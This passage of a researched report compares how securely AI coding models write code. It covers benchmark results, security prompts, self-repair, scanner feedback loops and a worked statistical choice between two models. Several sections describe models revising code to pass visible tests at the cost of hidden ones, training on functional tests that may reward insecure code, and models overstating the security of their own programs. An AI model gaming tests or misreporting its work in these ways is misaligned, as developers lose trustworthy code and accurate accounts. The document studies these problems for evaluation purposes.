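|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench (28 applications), no reminder | 26 | 17 | 35% |
| BaxBench, general requirements | 21 | 18 | 14% |
| BaxBench, list of tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 | 15% |
| DualGauge (59 tasks), no requirements | 25 | 12 | 52% |
| DualGauge, general requirements | 20 | 18 | 10% |

The requirements greatly reduced the vulnerability rate on both benchmarks, but they also reduced the number of working programs. The gain in programs that were both working and secure was not statistically significant on either benchmark.

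Of the six BaxBench applications that worked only without the requirements, four failed because they enforced rules that the test inputs broke. One accepted only passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register a user with the password "pass1". The other two applications contained real errors.

Strict input checks can also hide flaws, because an exploit can't run if the application rejects its input. In 17 pairs of applications, all the exploits ran on both the version with the requirements and the version without them. In four of these pairs, only the version without the requirements was insecure. The reverse never happened, but the difference could still be due to chance.

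Supplying requirements also helps to show whether a remaining flaw arose because the model failed to implement a requirement or because the requirements didn't cover the danger. In one application, none of the 41 requirements mentioned slow text searches, and the program was vulnerable to one. When the model was given the list of tested weaknesses, it avoided the flaw, so it was able to write the safe version.

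These experiments support the Codex argument that models often write less secure code than they can. In the BaxBench test, naming the dangers cut the share of Opus 4.5's working applications that were insecure by more than half, to 15%. The remaining failures show that an incomplete request doesn't explain all of the insecure code. Naming the weakness helped Claude Sonnet 4 much less in the large projects of SusVibes.

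CodeAssay at first seems to contradict these results. Siddeeq and colleagues told seven models to prioritise security, check all inputs and avoid dangerous functions such as `eval`. The instruction did not significantly change any model's functional score, and two static analysers did not report consistently fewer problems. For three models, one of the analysers, Bandit, reported the same total with and without the instruction.

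But there was little for the analysers to find. Across 120 tasks that every model solved, Bandit reported between 8 and 21 findings for each combination of model and prompt. Bandit also misses many vulnerabilities, as Dai and colleagues found. Siddeeq and colleagues therefore say that their results don't rule out an improvement in security.

Every model's code became longer and more complex under the security prompt. The average length of Claude Sonnet 5's programs for the 120 tasks rose from 18 to 36 lines, and the average complexity of Gemini 2.5 Flash's functions rose from 5.8 to 9.2. A team that adds such an instruction to every request should expect more code to maintain, even for tasks with no security risk.

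Asking a model to repair its own insecure code has worked poorly. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next to fix their insecure Python programs without changing what the programs did. The models fixed none of the flaws that required replacing an unsafe library function. They kept the unsafe call and added superficial checks around it.

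When the prompt explicitly allowed such replacements, GPT-4o mini removed 35% of these vulnerabilities and Gemini 42%, while Qwen removed almost none. So the original instruction had limited the repairs two of the models made. But the repairs usually broke the program, and fewer than 5% of any model's results were both working and secure. When shown pairs of unsafe and safe programs, the models removed more than 60% of the vulnerabilities, but again most of the repairs broke the program. Many of these failures in GPT-4o mini's code came from a missing line break at the end of the output.

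### Training that rewards passing tests

Companies also train models on programming tasks with automatic tests, and reward them for programs that pass. If the reward depends only on functional tests, the safe and unsafe versions of `find_user` get the same reward, as do a clear program and a muddled one. This is a plausible explanation for why models write code that passes its tests but is insecure or hard to maintain, though the evidence is indirect. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of a model, rewarding one for functional tests alone and the other for security as well, and comparing their code.

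One suggestive case is a CWEval task that involves searching a text. Earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek write code that searches for the user's exact words. The newest flagships write code that treats the words as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different texts. This makes the function more flexible but lets an attacker supply a pattern that takes extremely long to check. For example, `(a+)+$` looks for groups of the letter a at the end of a text. If the text is thirty a's followed by a b, there are more than 500 million ways to divide the a's into groups, and Python's search function tries them all before reporting no match.

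Training on functional tests could favour such flexible solutions because they handle more kinds of request. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that newer models' training may favour general constructs, but they do not establish whether it does.

CodeAssay gives a small-scale example of how revising code to pass visible tests can make it fail hidden ones. Each model was given half of the tests for a task and could revise its program once if the program failed them. The other half were kept hidden for grading. GPT-4o mini's revisions made four more programs pass the hidden tests but broke three that had passed them. The experiment involved no training, so it is only an analogy for training a model to pass tests.

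In several model families, the conditional vulnerability rate has fallen more than it should have if rewards for functional tests were the main influence on security. The companies may also train their models for security, or skills the models learn for functional tests may help them write secure code.

A rough check of CodeAssay's results gives no sign that models trained to pass tests neglect style. The correlations below are new calculations from the published averages for the seven models under the standard prompt. On the 120 tasks that every model solved, models with higher functional scores had fewer style violations per hundred lines (−0.88), excluding stray spaces, which an automatic formatter can remove. With stray spaces included, the correlation is −0.07, but they make up nearly all the violations of two Claude models. Higher-scoring models also tended to write longer programs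 (+0.69), although with seven models that result is not statistically significant. Sonar's 2025 data show the same pattern.

### Longer programs

Every extra line is another place for a fault, and Sonar found more issues in total when there was more code. There is also good evidence that length causes maintainability problems, since a line count matched experts' ratings of Java files as well as any tool did.

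The effect of code length on security is less clear, because safety checks also add code. Vero and colleagues compared working solutions that the same model wrote for the same BaxBench task, and found that the secure ones were on average 5.9% longer than the insecure ones. For the calculator task, which needs extra checks to be safe, the difference was 15%.

Both patterns can hold at once. A larger feature usually handles more files, queries and user input, which gives an attacker more to try, but within one feature the extra lines may be checks that block attacks. Length alone is therefore a poor sign that code is insecure, and a team that pushes a model to write the shortest possible code may lose some of those checks.

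### Whether models know when their code is insecure

A model that wrote insecure code would still be useful if it could reliably flag that code, because reviewers could concentrate on the programs it flagged. Siddiq and colleagues tested whether their three models could do this, using 36,000 programs that the models wrote for 100 security-critical Python tasks. After each program, they asked the model for the probability that the code was secure, assuming it passed its functional tests.

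A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the programs it rates at 80% really are secure. To measure this, the researchers sorted the programs into ten groups by stated confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |sᵢ − pᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of programs in a group, N the total number, sᵢ the share that was secure and pᵢ the average confidence. A model that gave 90% for every program when only half were secure would have an error of 0.40.

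| Model | Working programs | Working and secure | Calibration error, all programs | Calibration error, working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 14% | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54% | 17% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14% | 6% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

All three models were overconfident. The errors for all programs exaggerate the problem, because Siddiq and colleagues counted every broken program as insecure even though they had told the models to assume that the code worked. The working programs are a fairer test, and on those the models were still off by 15 to 29 percentage points.

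High confidence did not guarantee security. Of all GPT-4o mini's programs, 33.9% had a confidence of at least 80% but were broken or insecure. The paper's discussion treats this figure as the failure rate among high-confidence programs, which greatly understates that rate. Only 14% of all the programs were secure, so even if all of those had high confidence, the failure rate would be about 71%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen.

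Calibration was worse on 125 tasks where the models had to repair a known vulnerability in a real project, with an error of about 0.7 for each model. Many patches left the project unable to be built into a running program, and these again counted as insecure. Among the patches that did build, the error was still about 0.5.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are well behind the current flagship models, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models. Functional tests improved the estimates more reliably than any change to the prompt. Discarding the programs that failed the tests cut the calibration error by 31–39%, but it also removed 46–86% of the code.

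## Choosing a model for an engineering team

The functional score is most useful to an engineering team for drawing up a shortlist. A model that fails half of its tasks wastes developers' time even if its code is secure, and a difference of 20 points on the same benchmark usually reflects a real difference in ability. But the leading models' scores are too close together to show which is best, and a higher score is only weak evidence of more secure code. A team can choose among three or four strong models by testing them on its own work.

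### Building the test

The best tasks come from the team's own codebase, in the languages and frameworks it uses. Models are also less likely to have seen private tasks in training. A team that has fixed vulnerabilities can turn each one into a task, as SusVibes does, by removing the affected feature and asking the model to write it again. The team then adds a test that attacks the feature and checks that test against both the vulnerable and the fixed code. Teams without such a history could copy the format of *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026), which pairs runnable web applications with functional tests and targeted security tests.

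The requests used to test a model should resemble those developers write, and the model should run in the harness the team will use. The functional and security tests have to run on the same program, so that the team can classify it as broken, working but insecure, or working and secure. The team also records the CWE number for every insecure program.

Models with similar overall scores can differ widely on a particular task. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder on Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many mistakes before a program can run. Each model wrote 80 programs, half for each of two standard encryption algorithms, AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305. DeepSeek produced 20 programs that compiled, and the other two models produced 18 each. But all the GPT-4o and DeepSeek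 programs that compiled used AES, while 15 of Gemini's 18 used ChaCha20. A team that needed ChaCha20 would have got nothing usable from GPT-4o or DeepSeek.

The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the ten programs that a model wrote for the same prompt were probably near copies of one another. The effective sample is therefore little more than 24 combinations of model, algorithm and prompt. The wording of the prompt also affected how many programs compiled, from 21 of 60 after a plain request to only 4 of 60 when the model first had to answer questions about security.

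CodeQL raised two alerts on the 56 programs that compiled, and both were false. It flagged an array of zeros as a hard-coded value, although the program filled the array with random bytes before using it. A checker that Elsayed and colleagues wrote for encryption code found problems in 32 programs, mostly careless error handling that lets an attacker crash the program with malformed data. Two programs had critical flaws. One contained a fixed key, and the other encrypted two messages with the same nonce, a number that is safe to use only once. A team can check whether its own scanner misses such flaws by running it on the programs that failed the security tests.

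For short tasks, the models themselves cost little to run. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested eight commercial models on CWEval with a budget of $600, which paid for 95,200 programs at less than a cent each. Tasks in which an agent works through a whole repository will cost more, and someone has to write the security tests.

### Reading and repeating the results

Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to choose a model by how well it avoids the weaknesses that matter for their code. A team that builds web pages, for instance, should give cross-site scripting more weight than integer overflow. Nearly every model gets log injection and response splitting wrong, so they recommend manually reviewing any code that writes logs or HTTP headers, whichever model wrote it.

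The failure counts for a single weakness are usually too small to rank models. If a model writes ten programs that could contain a certain flaw and all ten are secure, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate still reaches 28% (using the Wilson method, which suits small samples). Several failures on the same weakness are a reason to write more tasks that test for it before drawing a conclusion.

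The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model's version, tier or harness, because some new versions and compact models have written less secure code than the models they replaced. Veracode, which sells security testing, likewise advises companies to test a new model by language, framework and type of weakness before making it the default.

The tasks also have to stay private. The UK Government's *AI Insights* guidance for its own developers, updated in December 2025, warns that most commercial assistants on free or personal licences record prompts to train their providers' models. A team that tests models through such an account could leak its tasks into the next version's training data.

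### A worked choice between two models

Suppose a team has tested two models. Model A's code works 90% of the time, and 30% of its working code is insecure. Model B's code works 80% of the time, and 15% of its working code is insecure. The team also has a scanner that catches 60% of the insecure programs from either model.

| Per 100 attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 90 | 80 |
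| Working and secure | 63 | 68 |
| Working but insecure | 27 | 12 |
| Insecure programs that the scanner misses | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Working and secure if the team repairs everything the scanner catches | 79.2 | 75.2 |

Model A has the higher functional score, but Model B has the higher joint score and produces fewer than half as many insecure programs. The scanner reduces the number of insecure programs from both models by the same proportion, so A's output still contains more than twice as many. To get 100 working programs, the team would need about 111 attempts with A and 125 with B, but 30 of A's working programs would be insecure, compared with 15 of B's.

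If the team can fix every program that the scanner catches, A yields more working, secure programs than B. The two models yield the same number when scanning and repair together secure a third of the insecure programs. Above that share, A yields more, but it still leaves more vulnerabilities in the product.

The better choice depends on how much work a missed vulnerability causes. If a broken program takes up an hour of a developer's time and repairing a flaw the scanner has caught takes half an hour, then per 100 attempts A saves ten hours on broken programs but needs nine more repairs, which take 4.5 hours. That leaves a saving of 5.5 hours, but the scanner also misses six more vulnerabilities in A's code. A is therefore the better choice only if a missed vulnerability causes less than about 55 minutes of work on average.

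That may be true of a prototype or an internal script that never handles untrusted input, but it is unlikely to be true of a public login page. If one missed vulnerability in a thousand led to a break-in that took 2,000 hours to clean up, each missed vulnerability would add an average of two hours of cleanup work, and B would be the better choice.

A can also be the better choice if its flaws are easier to find. Suppose that A's insecure programs mostly contain SQL injection, which the scanner catches 90% of the time, while B's mostly lack a permission check, which it catches 10% of the time. The scanner would miss 2.7 of A's insecure programs and 10.8 of B's. The team can see this only if it has recorded results separately for each type of weakness.

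### How large a lead has to be

B's lead of five points in working and secure code may be noise. The standard error of a share p measured on n tasks is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model succeeds on about 65% of 100 tasks, the standard error of that score is 4.8 percentage points. If two models were each tested on a different set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 times as large, or 6.7 points. Two equally good models would then differ by five points or more about half the time. For a five-point lead to be statistically significant at the 5% level, the team would need to test each model on about 700 tasks.

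The difference in insecure code is much clearer, because chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 27 against 12 only about one time in a hundred. A test with 100 tasks can therefore show that B's code contains fewer vulnerabilities, even though it can't show which model more often produces code that both works and is secure.

Running both models on the same tasks reduces noise, because neither model can get an easier set. Suppose both produce working and secure code for 60 of the 100 tasks, and neither does for 29. Only A succeeds on another three, and only B on the other eight, which gives the totals of 63 and 68. The standard error of the difference is now 3.3 points instead of 6.7.

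Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, used the McNemar test for paired results like these. The test counts only the tasks where the two results differ, and B leads eight to three on those 11 tasks. If each were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur 23% of the time, so B's lead is still not significant. With 300 tasks and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to nine, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

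Generating several programs per task also helps, since a model's output varies from run to run. Lunghi and colleagues saw this variation even at temperature zero in models they accessed over the internet, so they ran those models three times. But repeated runs don't replace additional tasks, because a model may make the same mistake in every program it writes for one task.

### The case for taking the strongest coder

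A team could also skip the comparison, choose the strongest coding model, and rely on scanning, review and repair to remove vulnerabilities. One good reason is that every model still writes some insecure code, so the team needs these checks anyway. Another is that new versions appear every few months, which soon makes a careful comparison out of date. The strongest model also saves time on every task, while attackers may never exploit many of the vulnerabilities.

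Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, tested automatic repair with GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks. Bandit scanned each program for security flaws, and Pylint scanned it for other problems. A script inserted the warnings into the code at the relevant lines, asked GPT-4o for a new version, and kept that version only if it did at least as well on the tests and warnings. The script repeated this up to ten times.

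When GPT-4o rewrote programs in response to warnings, the share with a security warning fell from 43–45% to 13–15%, depending on how many warnings it received at once. The share that passed the functional tests rose from about 37% to 47%, and maintainability warnings became much rarer. Many programs stopped improving after three or four rounds. About 5% of the rewrites added security flaws, so a team that uses this method should check each version before accepting it.

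However, the study used Bandit both to guide the repairs and to check the results, so it doesn't show how many programs became secure. In one example, GPT-4o had inserted a table's name directly into a database query, and Bandit flagged a risk of SQL injection. The rewrite replaced the table's name with a placeholder, and Blyth and colleagues describe the warning as resolved. But a placeholder can stand only for a value, such as the user's name in `find_user`, not for a table's name, so the new query fails every time. The function catches the error and returns nothing.

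Repeated rewriting can also make code less secure. In one experiment, five rounds of prompts meant to improve the code increased the number of vulnerabilities by 37.6%, according to *Generative AI in Software Development*, a June 2026 report by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large IT systems for justice and security.

Lunghi and colleagues gave scanner warnings to three models on three Python benchmarks. To avoid using a scanner to evaluate its own advice, they measured security independently, with security tests or exploits on two benchmarks and a language model as judge on the third, RiskyPy. On RiskyPy, they tested four ways of using the warnings with each model, for a total of 12 comparisons. The share of programs that worked and triggered no scanner warnings rose significantly in all 12. The share that worked and were secure according to the judge rose significantly in only two, both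 with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models. The judge may have missed some gains, since its verdicts matched those of each of two human experts on only about 73% of a sample of programs. The experts agreed with each other on 66%.

In the best case, a repair loop using a scanner raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were working and secure from 52.5% to 66.2%. The share that worked but were insecure fell from 43.8% to 11.4%, partly because the loop broke some of them, and the total share that worked fell from 96.3% to 77.6%. When DeepSeek criticised and revised its own code without a scanner, 63.5% of its programs were working and secure, so much of the gain may come from having the model review its own code.

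The loop's net gain of 13.7 points equals 31% of the programs that worked but were insecure. This is just under the third that model A needs to catch up with model B in the worked example. If repair did equally well there, both models would have about 71 or 72 working and secure programs per 100 attempts.

On the other two benchmarks, none of the methods significantly increased the share of working and secure code, and on BaxBench several reduced it. BaxBench's servers have to accept connections from other machines, and one scanner rule flags the setting that allows this. Although the prompt included an instruction to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases where the application had worked before, which made the server unreachable. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such warnings before they reach the model.

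A catch rate of 60% is also too high for some kinds of code. The scanners flagged 80–94% of the insecure working programs on RiskyPy, but its creators selected tasks that set off scanners. They flagged about a third of DeepSeek's insecure working programs on BaxBench, and only 4–6% of each model's on SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks covering common weaknesses. At a catch rate of 5%, the scanners would miss about 26 insecure programs per 100 attempts from model A and about 11 from model B.

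Other repair studies report large gains. *LLMs in DevSecOps*, a 2026 review of research on language models in software security, concludes that feedback makes automated repair more effective, but that the evidence comes mostly from benchmarks and open-source code. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026), a repair system cut the rate of security defects on 5,000 tasks from 49% to 19% for CodeLlama 7B and from 35% to 15% for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. These figures are based on tool warnings, so they may overstate the gain in the same way as Bandit's count.

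Lunghi and colleagues' results give a team another reason to choose a strong coding model. DeepSeek could often act on a warning that required restructuring the code, whereas the two older Qwen2.5 models often broke the program, and the larger of the two did little better than the smaller. But a shortlist already excludes weak models. If a scanner misses the same share of flaws from each of the strong models, the code from a model that produces more flaws will still have more after scanning. Human reviewers can catch some of the rest, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output doubled. For publicly accessible software, it is safer to choose a model with a low vulnerability rate and also scan its code.

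### What official bodies recommend

The UK Government guidance encourages developers to try several models, because models have different strengths by language and use case, and to use the simplest one that meets the need. It also calls for good test coverage, separate vulnerability scanners and human review before code enters a project's main branch. It doesn't describe a security test for comparing models.

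eu-LISA recommends mandatory review of AI-generated code with static analysis, and a separate review for typical AI mistakes such as hard-coded passwords. The internal evaluations it suggests concern productivity. It warns that models may have trained on benchmark tasks, yet it still calls SWE-bench Verified state of the art, four months after OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

In October 2024, the French and German cybersecurity agencies issued joint recommendations on using AI programming assistants (ANSSI, 2024). The recommendations call for risk analysis, investment in quality assurance teams and checks on generated code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted German-French Recommendations for the use of AI programming assistants*.

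In March 2026, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the companies that make coding tools must design and train them from the outset not to introduce vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. Buyers can press for this by asking vendors for joint scores on function and security with every new version. Santos de Moura and colleagues also want vendors to publish these scores.
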